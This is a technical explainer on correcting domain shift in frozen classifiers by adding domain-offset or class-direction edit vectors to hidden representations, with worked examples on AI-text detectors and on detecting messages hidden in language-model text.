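# Correcting for domain shift by editing a frozen model's hidden representations

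## Domain shift, frozen models and edit vectors

Domain shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives afterwards. It often lowers accuracy, and the usual remedy is more training. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also worked on a lighter remedy that leaves the trained model unchanged and corrects the numbers it computes internally for each new input by adding a vector computed beforehand from data.

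Detectors of machine-written text can lose much of their accuracy under domain shift. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) tests a detector built on RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, and trained to separate human answers from ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. Its cut-off was chosen on held-out data from that collection and then kept fixed. The detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its hit rates on the two classes) was 99.5% on new question-and-answer texts but 68.9% on Wikipedia text. On Wikipedia it still caught 89.3% of the machine-written passages, but it recognised only 48.4% of the human-written ones and flagged the rest as machine-written. The benchmark used for the Wikipedia test draws its machine-written text from several generators, not just ChatGPT, which may explain some of the missed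 machine-written passages but not the errors on human text.

How much accuracy a detector loses depends on which domain it was trained on and which it is tested on. In *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese text, a detector trained on news scored 86% to 89% on other kinds of writing. When trained on questions and answers, the same detector fell to 61.8% on legal text. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), every family of detectors lost between 5 and 30 points of AUROC when the test texts came from a different collection. AUROC measures how well a detector's scores rank one class above the other, so a drop means that the ranking got worse, which moving the cut-off would not fix.

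### Why a trained classifier misfires

Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, define a domain as a joint probability distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and labels y. The source domain is the one that supplied the labelled training data, and the target domain is the different one in which people want to use the model. The two distributions can differ in several ways, and Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, list four:

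- covariate shift: the inputs change, but the right label for a given input does not;
- label shift: the proportions of the classes change;
- conditional shift: the inputs within each class change;
- concept shift: the same inputs now carry different labels.

Most work on adapting models during use deals with covariate shift. Any method that compares only unlabelled inputs cannot correct for concept shift, because the inputs have the same distribution in both domains.

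A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and turns it into a new list. The list at a given layer is the hidden representation of the input, written z here. It is a vector, and usually a long one: in GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019, it has 1,600 entries for each token (a word or piece of a word). A classifier ends in a head, and in the simplest case this is a linear head, which computes a weighted sum of the representation plus a constant:

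score = w·z + b

The RoBERTa detector converts this score to a probability and labels a text machine-written when the probability is at least 0.76 (a score of about 1.15). The representations whose score equals this cut-off form a flat surface called the decision boundary. Training places the boundary where it best separates the two classes of source texts.

That procedure does not determine where the representations of target texts will fall. In a hypothetical example, the cut-off is 0, human-written source texts score around −2 and machine-written ones score around +2. If the vocabulary and sentence length of a new domain raise every score by 3, human texts score around +1 and machine texts around +5, so the classifier labels all of them machine-written. The two classes are still as far apart, but the cut-off no longer separates them.

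RoBERTa's errors on Wikipedia are consistent with this explanation, but hit rates alone cannot confirm it, because they could look similar if the model were simply worse at separating the two classes. The direction of the error also varies with the model. BERT, an older, related model trained on the same data, recognised every human-written text in a set of peer reviews but missed half of the machine-written ones.

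### The recipe

A frozen model is a trained model whose weights nobody changes any further. Correcting it through its hidden representations takes five steps.

1. Train the model on labelled source data in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze all its weights.
3. Run two chosen groups of inputs through the frozen model, record their representations at one layer, and average each group.
4. Subtract one average from the other. The difference is the edit vector, v.
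5. At test time, add a multiple of v to the representation of each new input at that layer, and let the rest of the network run as usual.

In symbols, the edited representation is

z′ = z + αv

where the coefficient α is the editing strength. A negative α subtracts the vector, and α = 0 gives back the original model. The edit costs one vector addition per input and requires no gradient computation.

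Language-model researchers call v a steering vector and use the same arithmetic to change the tone or content of generated text. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) gives the now standard form, in which v is the mean hidden state over texts that show some concept minus the mean over texts that lack it. This vector is scaled by a strength and added at every step of generation. The direction can also come from the weights of a linear classifier trained to separate the two groups, or from the first principal component of many pairwise differences. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes several of these methods and uses the difference of means for its own vectors because it is simpler and well supported.

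The usual justification for editing a representation by adding one vector is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode many properties of an input as directions in the space of representations. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering belongs beside fine-tuning and prompting as a way of adapting models. They rely only on a weak version of the hypothesis, which requires approximate linear structure to be common and stable enough for interventions to work in practice. They also warn that one direction often carries several properties, so an edit aimed at one can disturb another.

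The layer to edit is a separate choice. One can calculate the exact effect of an edit just before a linear head. When the edit is earlier in the network, the remaining layers transform the change in ways that are hard to predict. People usually choose the layer by experiment.

### Domain offset and class direction

Step 3 does not specify which two groups to average, and the choice can produce two quite different vectors. *REED* (Lei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest comparison because it builds both for linguistic steganalysis, the detection of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

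The domain offset compares domains. It is the mean representation of target inputs minus the mean representation of source inputs:

v = μₜ − μₛ

Lei and colleagues estimated the difference vector μₜ − μₛ from 1,000 source texts and 1,000 target texts. They subtracted it from every target text's representation with strength 1, which is α = −1 in the formula above. This moves the target average to μₜ − (μₜ − μₛ) = μₛ, the source average. Every target representation moves by the same amount, so the distances between them don't change. The method doesn't require knowing which target texts contain a hidden message. It assumes that the new domain has displaced all representations in roughly the same way.

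The class direction compares classes. It is the difference between the mean representations of two classes within the source data, here texts with a hidden message (μ₁) and texts without one (μ₀):

v = μ₁ − μ₀

Computing this vector requires source labels but no target data, so it can be done before anyone has seen the new domain. The vector contains no information about how the target differs from the source. Using it assumes that the direction separating the classes in the source also separates them in the target. Lei and colleagues also applied the vector differently. They scaled it to length 1, measured how far each test text lay from μ₀ along it, and moved the text further along the same line in proportion to that distance. This moved texts away from μ₀, whether they started on the hidden-message side or the other side.

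Both vectors are differences of means and both go into the same formula, which makes them easy to mix up. They can also mix in the data. The mean of a data set depends on its class proportions: if a share π of the inputs belongs to class 1, the overall mean is πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀. Now suppose that the target differs from the source only in these proportions. The domain offset is then

μₜ − μₛ = (πₜ − πₛ)(μ₁ − μ₀)

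which is a multiple of the class direction and has nothing to do with style or vocabulary. If half the source texts carry hidden messages but only a tenth of the target texts do, subtracting the offset pushes every target text towards the hidden-message class by 0.4 times the distance between the class means. Lei and colleagues worked with data sets that held equal numbers of both classes, so their experiments do not test this case. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) acknowledges the same mixture in an image-classification method that subtracts a running target mean, and reports a loss of at most 0.46 percentage points when only the class proportions changed. That is reassuring for that method. A detector looking for something rare may face a much larger imbalance.

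### What data each approach needs

The available data determine which vector one can use, and the field also names its problem settings by what data are available. In domain adaptation, one has labelled source data and unlabelled target data beforehand. In domain generalization, one has no target data until the model is in use. The domain offset therefore belongs to domain adaptation and the class direction to domain generalization. Test-time adaptation means adjusting a model, or its activations, while it processes unlabelled target data.

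| | Source data | Target data | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain offset | inputs; the vector needs no labels | unlabelled, beforehand | activations |
| Class direction | inputs with labels | none | activations |
| Domain adaptation | inputs with labels | unlabelled, beforehand | usually the weights |
| Domain generalization | inputs with labels | none | usually nothing after training |
| Test-time adaptation | usually none beyond the trained model | unlabelled, during use | weights, normalization statistics, activations or prompts |
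| Fine-tuning | none beyond the trained model | labelled | weights |

The boundaries between these categories are not always firm. Liang and colleagues count a method as test-time adaptation even if it goes through the whole unlabelled target set several times before making any prediction. Xiao and Snoek call such methods source-free domain adaptation and reserve "test-time adaptation" for methods that adapt during inference. A domain offset can also count as test-time adaptation if someone stores the source mean and estimates the target mean from the inputs as they arrive.

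Fine-tuning, the last row, is further training on the new task or domain. In its ordinary supervised form, it needs labelled target examples, which are often the scarcest resource. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the resources needed by keeping the original weights fixed and training only a small addition to each chosen weight matrix. This addition is the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. An edit vector at the same point would have 1,000 numbers, none of which would come from further training.

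### Where the method comes from

The idea has two origins, and the older is in image recognition. In *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015) introduced CORAL, which removes the correlations among source features, gives them the correlations of the target features, and then trains a classifier on the result. CORAL assumes that normalization has already set both means to zero, so it corrects differences that remain after a domain offset has been removed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) introduced AdaBN in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*. Many image networks contain normalization layers that subtract a stored mean from each activation and divide by a stored standard deviation, both computed from the training data. AdaBN recomputes these two statistics on unlabelled target images and leaves the learned weights unchanged. Li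 and colleagues hypothesized that the weights store what the network has learned about labels, while the statistics store what is particular to the domain. In a pilot test, a linear classifier used these statistics to separate batches from two image collections almost perfectly. When the source and target standard deviations are equal, AdaBN is equivalent to subtracting a domain offset at every normalization layer, because replacing the source mean μₛ with the target mean μₜ has the same effect as first subtracting μₜ − μₛ from the activation. These methods are still in use. In *Input- and Feature-Space Correction for Cross-Hospital IHC Grading*, Lee, Gallardo and Kanan (2026) compared versions of them on tissue images and found that aligning the means brought most of the benefit.

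The other line of work comes from generative models. Ostermann and colleagues trace it to image generators of the 2010s, in which moving a point along a fixed direction could change a facial expression. For language models, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) took the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts, multiplied it by an "injection coefficient" and added it at one layer. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (December 2023) averaged this difference over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (also December 2023) subtracted the mean activation over a sample of training data from the mean over a data set with the desired character. This is the same subtraction as in a domain offset, but steering uses it to push the model's output towards the second data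 set, whereas a correction for domain shift uses it to remove that data set's peculiarities.

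## What an edit does to a linear classifier

When an edit comes immediately before a linear head, simple algebra gives its exact effect on the classifier's decisions. Subtracting a domain offset is equivalent to moving the decision threshold. The class-direction edit is equivalent to changing the weights as well, so it can change how the classifier ranks inputs.

### Subtracting a domain offset

Take a head that computes the score w·z + b and assigns an input to class 1 when the score is above 0. (One can absorb any other cut-off into b. A head with two outputs that picks the larger one also fits, with w and b as the differences between the two outputs' weights and constants.) Let v = μₜ − μₛ be the domain offset, and let α now stand for how much of it one subtracts, so that α = 1 is the full correction. The score of the edited representation is

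w·(z − αv) + b = (w·z + b) − α w·v

The last term does not contain z, so the edit changes every input's score by the same amount. Moving the cut-off from 0 to α w·v instead would produce the same decisions.

An offset edit in front of a linear head adds the same constant to every score. This does not change the order of the scores, so the edit cannot recover any AUROC lost in the new domain. The same holds for any transformation that preserves the order, as *ARMD-Predict* (2026) notes of the two it uses to calibrate predictions of antibiotic resistance. AUROC is also useless for judging whether an offset edit has helped. It ignores calibration entirely, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, so it does not reveal a misplaced cut-off.

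The offset may have a thousand entries, but the head reduces it to one number, w·v. Any part of v perpendicular to w has no effect, however large it is. That one number also has a simple meaning:

w·v = (w·μₜ + b) − (w·μₛ + b)

This is the mean target score minus the mean source score. With a linear head, one could therefore do without the vector by averaging the scores in each domain and subtracting the difference from the target scores. At α = 1, the edit makes the two mean scores equal.

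In a logistic classifier, the score is the log-odds of class 1, and adding a constant to it is an old correction called intercept-only recalibration. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses labelled target cases to choose the constant so that the average predicted probability matches the observed rate of the outcome. A domain offset provides a constant without target labels, but it assumes that the mean score should be the same in both domains.

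Some theory supports a plain translation. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) proved that, among affine maps (which multiply a representation by a matrix and add a vector) that give one group of representations the same mean as another, adding the difference of the means changes the representations least, measured by squared distance. This translation leaves the group's covariances unchanged. They also derived the smallest change that matches both means and covariances. That map multiplies z by a matrix W, which for a linear head is equivalent to replacing the weights w with Wᵀw, so unlike a translation it can change the ranking. Neither result is about accuracy, and the smallest edit that aligns two means is a good one only if the means ought to be aligned.

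### Moving along the class direction

With v now standing for the class direction, scaled to length 1, and μ₀ for the source mean of class 0, the edit that Lei and colleagues used is

z′ = z + λ((z − μ₀)·v)v

Putting z′ into the head and collecting the terms that contain z gives another linear classifier, with

new weights: w + λ(w·v)v

new constant: b − λ(w·v)(μ₀·v)

The new weight vector is the old one plus a multiple of v. If w·v is positive, the weight vector turns towards v, and the boundary becomes closer to perpendicular to v. w·v is positive for any head that scores the class-1 mean above the class-0 mean. The component of w along v grows by a factor of 1 + λ, and the rest of w stays the same. If w and v start 45° apart, λ = 1.5 reduces the angle to about 22°.

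Unless w and v are already parallel, this turn changes how the classifier ranks the inputs, so AUROC can go up or down. There is little reason to expect a gain on the source data. When two classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance, the best linear classifier follows the difference between their means but gives less weight to noisy directions, and training will have approximated that classifier. Turning towards v could still help on target data if the trained weights rely on correlations that hold only in the source.

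The edit also moves the decision boundary. It leaves the class-0 mean, μ₀, unchanged, so the score there is the same for every λ. It raises the scores of inputs that lie on the class-1 side of μ₀ along v and lowers the scores of those on the other side. As λ grows, the boundary approaches the hyperplane through μ₀ perpendicular to v. If class 0 is symmetric about its mean, a boundary there would misclassify half of its source examples.

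### A worked example

Suppose z is a single number. In the source, z has mean 0 for class 0 and mean 2 for class 1. It is normally distributed within each class with standard deviation 1, and the classes are equally common. The best cut-off is 1, halfway between the means. It lies one standard deviation from each mean, which gives an accuracy of 84.1%.

Now suppose every target input shifts by −0.6, so the class means are −0.6 and 1.4. The cut-off is 1.6 standard deviations above the first mean and 0.4 below the second. The classifier gets 94.5% of class 0 and 65.5% of class 1 right, an average of 80.0%. The table shows the effect of the two edits. Its third column gives the value of the unedited z above which the classifier chooses class 1.

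| Target shift | Edit | Effective cut-off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | none | 1.0 | 80.0% |
| −0.6 | domain offset, α = 1 | 0.4 | 84.1% |
| −0.6 | domain offset, α = 2 | −0.2 | 80.0% |
| −0.6 | class direction, λ = 1.5 | 0.4 | 84.1% |
| +0.6 | none | 1.0 | 80.0% |
| +0.6 | domain offset, α = 1 | 1.6 | 84.1% |
| +0.6 | class direction, λ = 1.5 | 0.4 | 70.3% |

With α = 2, the correction overshoots by as much as the original shift. Accuracy is the same as before the correction, but most of the errors are now in class 0.

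The class-direction edit multiplies z by 1 + λ, because μ₀ is 0, so the effective cut-off is 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 1.5 this is 0.4, which happens to be exactly right for a shift of −0.6. When the shift is +0.6, the right cut-off is 1.6, so the same edit moves the cut-off the wrong way and lowers accuracy by almost ten points. With no shift, λ = 1.5 would lower accuracy from 84.1% to 80.0%.

A shift of δ is corrected by λ = −δ/(1 + δ), which is positive only when δ is between −1 and 0. A shift to the right needs a negative λ, and no finite λ can correct a shift of −1 or beyond, because the cut-off never gets past the class-0 mean. The source data contain no information about δ, so they cannot determine λ or even its sign. Every positive λ makes this classifier choose class 1 more often, which helps if the new domain has made it choose class 1 too rarely. Lei and colleagues used values of λ from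 0.1 to 5.0, which would put the cut-off in the example between 0.91 and 0.17.

### When the class mix changes

The domain offset did well in the example because both domains had equal numbers of each class. Suppose instead that class 1 makes up only 10% of the target, with the same shift of −0.6. The target mean is then 0.9 × (−0.6) + 0.1 × 1.4 = −0.4. The source mean is 1, so the measured offset is −1.4, of which −0.6 is the real shift and −0.8 comes from the change in class proportions.

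| Correction | Effective cut-off | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 91.6% | 80.0% |
| subtract the measured offset, −1.4 | −0.4 | 61.8% | 77.2% |
| subtract the real shift, −0.6 | 0.4 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| cut-off with the highest accuracy | 1.5 | 93.0% | 72.1% |

Subtracting the measured offset cuts accuracy from 91.6% to 61.8%. Accuracy overstates how well the unedited classifier performs, since always predicting class 0 would score 90%. But balanced accuracy also falls, from 80.0% to 77.2%.

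In the third row, someone who knew the real shift and removed exactly that would raise balanced accuracy to 84.1% but lose 7.5 points of plain accuracy. When class 1 is rare, the cut-off for predicting it has to be higher to maximize plain accuracy, so the one that suited the balanced source is too low. Whether the edit helps therefore depends on how important it is to find the rare class.

Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, prove that this is no accident of the numbers. Their model has two normal classes with equal spread and a cut-off halfway between them, as in the example. If only the class proportions change, moving the cut-off by the change in the mean is always worse than leaving it alone. The best cut-off is

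midpoint + (σ²/d) ln((1 − π)/π)

where σ is the standard deviation, d the distance between the class means and π the share of class 1. As class 1 becomes rarer, the overall mean falls and the best cut-off rises. The edit follows the mean.

The standard remedy for a change in class proportions moves the log-odds in the opposite direction from the edit. *ARMD-Predict* offers hospitals such a remedy, which adjusts each predicted probability to the local rate of resistance. It assumes that resistant and susceptible cases each look the same everywhere and that only their proportions differ. In the example without any shift, when class 1 falls from 50% to 10%, the remedy subtracts ln 9, or about 2.2, from the log-odds, while subtracting the domain offset adds 1.6.

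A mean offset of −0.6 could come from a real shift with balanced classes or from a fall in class 1 from 50% to 20% with no shift, and the mean alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Subtracting the offset raises accuracy from 80.0% to 84.1% in the first case and lowers it from 84.1% to 71.3% in the second. Jhawar and Wang prove more generally that two targets with the same mean can require opposite decisions. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that real shifts often combine the two changes.

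Aligning more than the means doesn't solve this. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) shows that when the features have the same distribution in both domains but the class proportions differ, a classifier that makes no errors on the source must make some on the target. Its target error is at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of proportions, a measure of how much they differ. This minimum rises as the features align more closely.

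The shape of the target distribution carries information that its mean lacks. In the example, the target values form a large group around −0.6 and a small one around 1.4, and with enough data one could fit both groups and estimate the shift and the proportions separately. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) explains that unlabelled target data can determine the new class distributions if each class has only moved and stretched, but not if the classes change in arbitrary ways.

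A less demanding approach is to use the classifier's own predictions as labels. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tried it on images of white blood cells. They took 15 frozen image encoders, trained a linear classifier on each with cells from one collection, and tested on three others. As a baseline correction, they standardised the representations of each test collection with that collection's own mean and standard deviation. This helped when the cell types were balanced, but it lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 when they were in the proportions of real blood, where neutrophils dominate. Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight.

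They then averaged the representations within each predicted class and took the mean of those averages, so that a common cell type no longer counted for more than a rare one. Averaged over the encoders, this scored higher than no correction in all 18 combinations of target collection and class mix, with a mean gain of 0.059, compared with 0.053 from balancing the mean alone. For individual encoders, the correction lowered the score in 29 of 270 results, by as much as 0.09. Correcting only for the class proportions, without changing the representations, lowered the score in all 18 combinations.

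In the one-dimensional example, the same method gives an offset of −0.47 instead of −1.4. This is close to the real shift of −0.6, even though the classifier's predictions are wrong for a third of class 1. The new offset brings balanced accuracy to 83.9%. Plain accuracy is 86.4%, still below the 91.6% without an edit, because the change in class proportions needs a separate correction afterwards.

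### When a translation is the right correction

Subtracting the offset fully restores the source accuracy if both classes have moved by the same amount along w, their spread along w is unchanged, and the class proportions are the same in the two samples. If the classes have moved by different amounts, the edit can still centre the cut-off between them, but it can't restore their separation. Suppose class 0 moves from 0 to 0.5 and class 1 from 2 to 1.5. The overall mean stays at 1, so the measured offset is zero and the accuracy is 69.1% with or without the edit.

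Moving the scores was right in one mammography study. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, trained a network to detect breast cancer. They chose the cut-off on images from one scanner, at the point where sensitivity (the share of cancers it flags) equalled specificity (the share of healthy images it clears). On a scanner from another manufacturer, the AUROC stayed high, but the cut-off was so wrong that Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was only 0.295. Mapping the distribution of the new scores onto the old one, without using labels, raised the index to 0.651.

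On two other scanners, the index hardly changed (from 0.599 to 0.594 and from 0.644 to 0.640), though the mapping largely restored the intended balance between the two kinds of error. The mapping is more flexible than a translation because it can stretch some ranges of scores and compress others, but it never reverses the order of the scores, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. It also requires the disease to be about equally common in both sets of images, which is plausible in a screening programme. Cancers appeared in 1.8% to 2.5% of the images from every scanner.

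The edit also requires enough target data to measure the offset. Jhawar and Wang compare leaving a classifier unchanged with recentring it on the mean of n unlabelled target examples, when the classes are balanced and the shift is a pure translation. Recentring helps only if the shift is larger than a critical size, which for large n is roughly √((d/2)² + σ²)/√n. In the worked example, this is 0.14 for 100 target examples and 0.045 for 1,000, far below the shift of 0.6. Half of the sampling variance behind these figures comes from chance variation in the sample's class proportions.

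### Nonlinear heads and earlier layers

These results hold only if the edit comes directly before a linear head. If the head is nonlinear, subtracting αv changes the score by roughly α times the slope of the score in the direction of v, and that slope differs from input to input. For example, many networks contain units that output max(0, x). Such a unit gives different outputs for x = 0.5 and x = 1, but after a shift of −1 it outputs 0 for both, so later layers can no longer use it to distinguish the two inputs. A positive shift can have the opposite effect, giving different outputs for inputs that both produced 0 before. An edit at an earlier layer can therefore raise or lower AUROC, and the conclusion that lost AUROC cannot be recovered no longer applies.

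An experiment on earthquake damage shows how a real model can depart from the linear case. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, to judge whether buildings were unsafe. The edit vector was the mean representation of frightening scenes minus that of neutral ones, and half of it was added at layers 22 to 24. The model then flagged 75.7% of the unsafe buildings, up from 27.0%. Zhou analysed the change using two quantities from signal detection theory. The criterion c rises with the evidence required for an answer of "unsafe", and the discrimination d′ measures how well the model separates unsafe buildings from the rest. The criterion fell from 1.354 to −0.161, much as it would if the cut-off had moved, but d′ also fell, from 1.521 to 1.027.

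The fall in d′ is weak evidence on its own, because the unedited model raised no false alarms, which makes d′ infinite without a statistical adjustment. Zhou's comparison with an actual change of cut-off is more informative. The edited model flagged 38 buildings. Zhou also lowered the cut-off on the unedited model's probability of "unsafe" until it flagged 38, which gave a d′ of 0.529. These figures imply that 28 of the 38 buildings flagged by the edited model were unsafe, compared with 25 of the 38 flagged by lowering the cut-off. A difference of three buildings in a test of 65 is too small to establish that the edit is the better method. It does show that the edit did something other than move the cut-off on that probability, because the two methods would then have flagged the same 38 buildings.

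## Detecting hidden messages in text from a new domain

Linguistic steganography hides a secret message inside ordinary-looking text. Encryption conceals a message's content, but an observer can still see that two people are exchanging encrypted data and can block them. Steganography tries to conceal that there is a message. In the standard illustration, two prison inmates plan an escape by letter while a warden reads everything and stops the correspondence if a letter looks suspicious. Linguistic steganalysis is the warden's task of detecting hidden messages. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a two-way classification in which a detector scores each text and flags it if the score reaches a threshold. The detector does not have to recover the message.

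This task is a hard test for domain-shift corrections because the traces of a hidden message are much fainter than the differences between a tweet and a news article. REED, the method of Lei and colleagues, applies both kinds of edit to this task.

### How a language model hides bits

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a random number normally determines which token comes next. In generative steganography, the bits of the secret message replace the random number. The recipient runs the same model on the same prompt and works out the bits from the token chosen at each step.

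Huffman coding is the easiest scheme to follow. It gives shorter codes to more likely words. Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.5 and "a" and "his" 0.25 each. Their codes are then 0, 10 and 11, and if the next bits of the message are 10, the sender writes "a". Encrypted bits look random, so over many such choices "the" appears half the time, which matches the model's probability. Real probabilities rarely match the code lengths this closely. A word with a probability of 0.4 and a one-bit code also appears half the time, and a detector can learn to recognize that distortion.

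Lei and colleagues tested Huffman coding and four other schemes:

- Arithmetic coding treats the message as a number between 0 and 1 and gives each token a slice of that range in proportion to its probability. The sender writes the token whose slice contains the number.
- ADG (adaptive dynamic grouping) sorts the tokens into groups of roughly equal total probability. The bits choose the group, and chance chooses the token within it.
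- Meteor relies on a secret key that sender and recipient share, and aims to make detection computationally infeasible.
- iMEC matches messages to texts in a way that leaves the model's probabilities exactly as they were.

According to Yan and colleagues, ADG and Meteor still change the model's distribution, and iMEC does not.

The texts came from three collections: tweets, film reviews and news articles. Each collection served as the source for the other two, which gives six transfer directions and, with five hiding schemes, 30 tasks. Half the texts carried a hidden message. Of the 60 detection methods that Yan and colleagues reviewed, 46 used the same tweets, 43 the same film reviews and 31 the same news articles. The collections date from 2009, 2011 and 2017, so a transfer between them is a real change of domain but provides little evidence about how people write now.

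### Subtracting the domain offset

In the domain-adaptation setting, Lei and colleagues started from two existing detectors, SANet and CADA. They subtracted the full domain offset (α = 1), which they estimated from 1,000 texts in each domain. The table gives averages over all tasks, in percent.

| Detector | Accuracy without edit | Accuracy with edit | F1 without edit | F1 with edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
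| SANet | 69.30 | 70.93 | 67.90 | 70.49 |
| CADA | 63.89 | 69.48 | 63.48 | 69.09 |

F1 combines the share of message-carrying texts that the detector flags with the share of flagged texts that carry a message, and it is high only when both shares are high.

The edit helped on most tasks but not all. On average, it raised CADA's accuracy by 5.6 points and SANet's by 1.6. Much of CADA's gain came from ADG, one of the five schemes, where accuracy rose from 53.2% to 65.8%. If the average weights all five schemes equally, the other four gained an average of about 3.8 points.

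An accuracy of 53% is barely better than guessing, but subtracting a constant vector could repair it if the detector still ranks texts well. Such a detector falls to 50% if the new domain pushes every score above the cut-off, and moving the scores back then recovers most of the lost accuracy. Lei and colleagues present their method as an alternative to "moving the learned decision boundary", but if the layer after the edit is linear, subtracting a fixed vector does move the boundary, as the previous section showed.

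They also varied α from 0 to 2. Average accuracy generally rose until α was about 1, then showed no consistent gain and sometimes fell. We would expect this if the measured offset is roughly the real shift. Setting α = 1 also makes the two means equal, which justifies the choice independently of the sweep.

It is less clear what the edit was added to. SANet and CADA are themselves domain-adaptation methods, and both normally train on unlabelled target texts. In *Pseudo-label Based Domain Adaptation for Zero-Shot Text Steganalysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe two penalties in SANet's training. CORAL penalises differences between the correlations of source and target features, and maximum mean discrepancy penalises differences between the averages of many functions of those features. The simplest, linear form of the second penalty measures the length of the domain offset. In *Class-Aware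 Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Linguistic Steganalysis (CADA)*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) first train a feature extractor to make the two domains hard to distinguish for a second network, which is trained to tell them apart. They then fine-tune the detector on target texts, using its own most confident predictions as labels.

Lei and colleagues write that they kept each method's training strategy and that the edit removes the offset such training leaves behind. But they also describe training a detector on source data and then freezing it, which leaves it unclear whether the detectors kept their adaptation losses. If they did, the edit improved models that had already learned from the target domain, and the experiment shows that it can supplement retraining with little extra compute. If they didn't, the experiment shows what the edit can do in place of retraining, but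 the baselines are weakened versions of SANet and CADA.

The scores give some reason to doubt the baselines, though they are not conclusive. In the separate domain-generalization experiments, a plain BERT classifier trained only on source data averaged 70.73% over the same kinds of task. That is higher than SANet or CADA without the edit, higher than CADA with it, and only 0.2 points lower than SANet with it. On ADG, where the edit greatly improved CADA, plain BERT scored 69.3%, still higher than the edited CADA. So the edit mostly raised two underperforming detectors to the level of a simple one. Lei and colleagues applied the edit only to SANet and CADA, so its effect on plain BERT is unknown.

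SANet scored higher in earlier tests by Luo and colleagues, who used the same three collections but a different variable-length coding scheme. Its average accuracy fell from 84.9% with one hidden bit per word to 74.2% with five. Lei and colleagues used high embedding rates, so their 69.3% fits the lower end of that range, although the hiding schemes differ too much for a direct comparison. Lei and colleagues also write that more hidden bits generally make the traces easier to detect, but Luo and colleagues found the opposite for all three detectors they tested. A plausible reason is that a scheme hiding one bit per word chooses between only two very likely words, which makes the text unusually predictable. Hiding more bits widens the choice and makes the text more varied.

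### Moving texts along the class direction

For the domain-generalization setting, Lei and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on the source domain and computed the class direction from 2,000 labelled source texts. As before, v is that direction scaled to length 1, and μ₀ is the mean of the cover texts, the ones without a message. The edit has two steps:

s = (z − μ₀)·v

z′ = z + λsv

The number s measures how far the text lies from the average cover text in the direction of message-carrying texts. The edit multiplies s by 1 + λ. When λ = 0.5, a text with s = 2 moves to s = 3, and a text with s = −2 moves to s = −3.

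The edit used one λ for each hiding scheme across all six transfer directions. The five values were 5.0, 2.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, with the smallest for iMEC. Averaged over all 30 tasks, accuracy was 70.73% without the edit and 71.87% with it, while F1 rose by 7.3 points, from 66.06% to 73.36%.

The gain in accuracy was small and uneven. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points for arithmetic coding, 6.3 for Huffman coding and 0.2 for ADG, but fell by 2.9 points for Meteor and 2.7 for iMEC. It improved on 18 of the 30 tasks and got worse on 12, while F1 improved on 26.

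### What the F1 gain consists of

Lei and colleagues emphasise F1, but when half the texts contain hidden messages, F1 can be high even for a detector that flags too many texts. A detector that flags every text has an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%, slightly above the unedited BERT classifier's average F1. A rise in F1 may therefore mean only that the detector flags more texts.

One can check this, because accuracy and F1 together determine the detector's two error rates when the classes are balanced. Let r be recall, the share of message-carrying texts that the detector flags, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of cover texts that it flags. Accuracy a is the average of r and 1 − f. F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the same number plus all the errors. With half the texts in each class, this becomes

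F1 = 2r / (2r + f + 1 − r) = r / (r + 1 − a)

and solving for the two rates gives

r = F1(1 − a)/(1 − F1)

f = r + 1 − 2a

For example, when a detector trained on tweets is tested on film reviews with messages hidden by arithmetic coding, its accuracy of 79.45% and F1 of 78.98% without editing imply a recall of 77.2% and a false-alarm rate of 18.3%.

The next table shows the results of this calculation for each task, averaged over the six directions. All figures are percentages, given before and after the edit. The iMEC row has no error rates because there is reason to doubt that its classes were balanced.

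| Hiding scheme | Accuracy | F1 | Recall | False alarms | Share of texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | 69.9 → 74.8 | 58.7 → 72.5 | 51 → 73 | 11 → 24 | 31 → 48 |
| Huffman coding | 70.7 → 76.9 | 62.0 → 76.8 | 49 → 78 | 8 → 24 | 29 → 51 |
| ADG | 69.3 → 69.5 | 64.0 → 72.4 | 55 → 80 | 16 → 41 | 35 → 61 |
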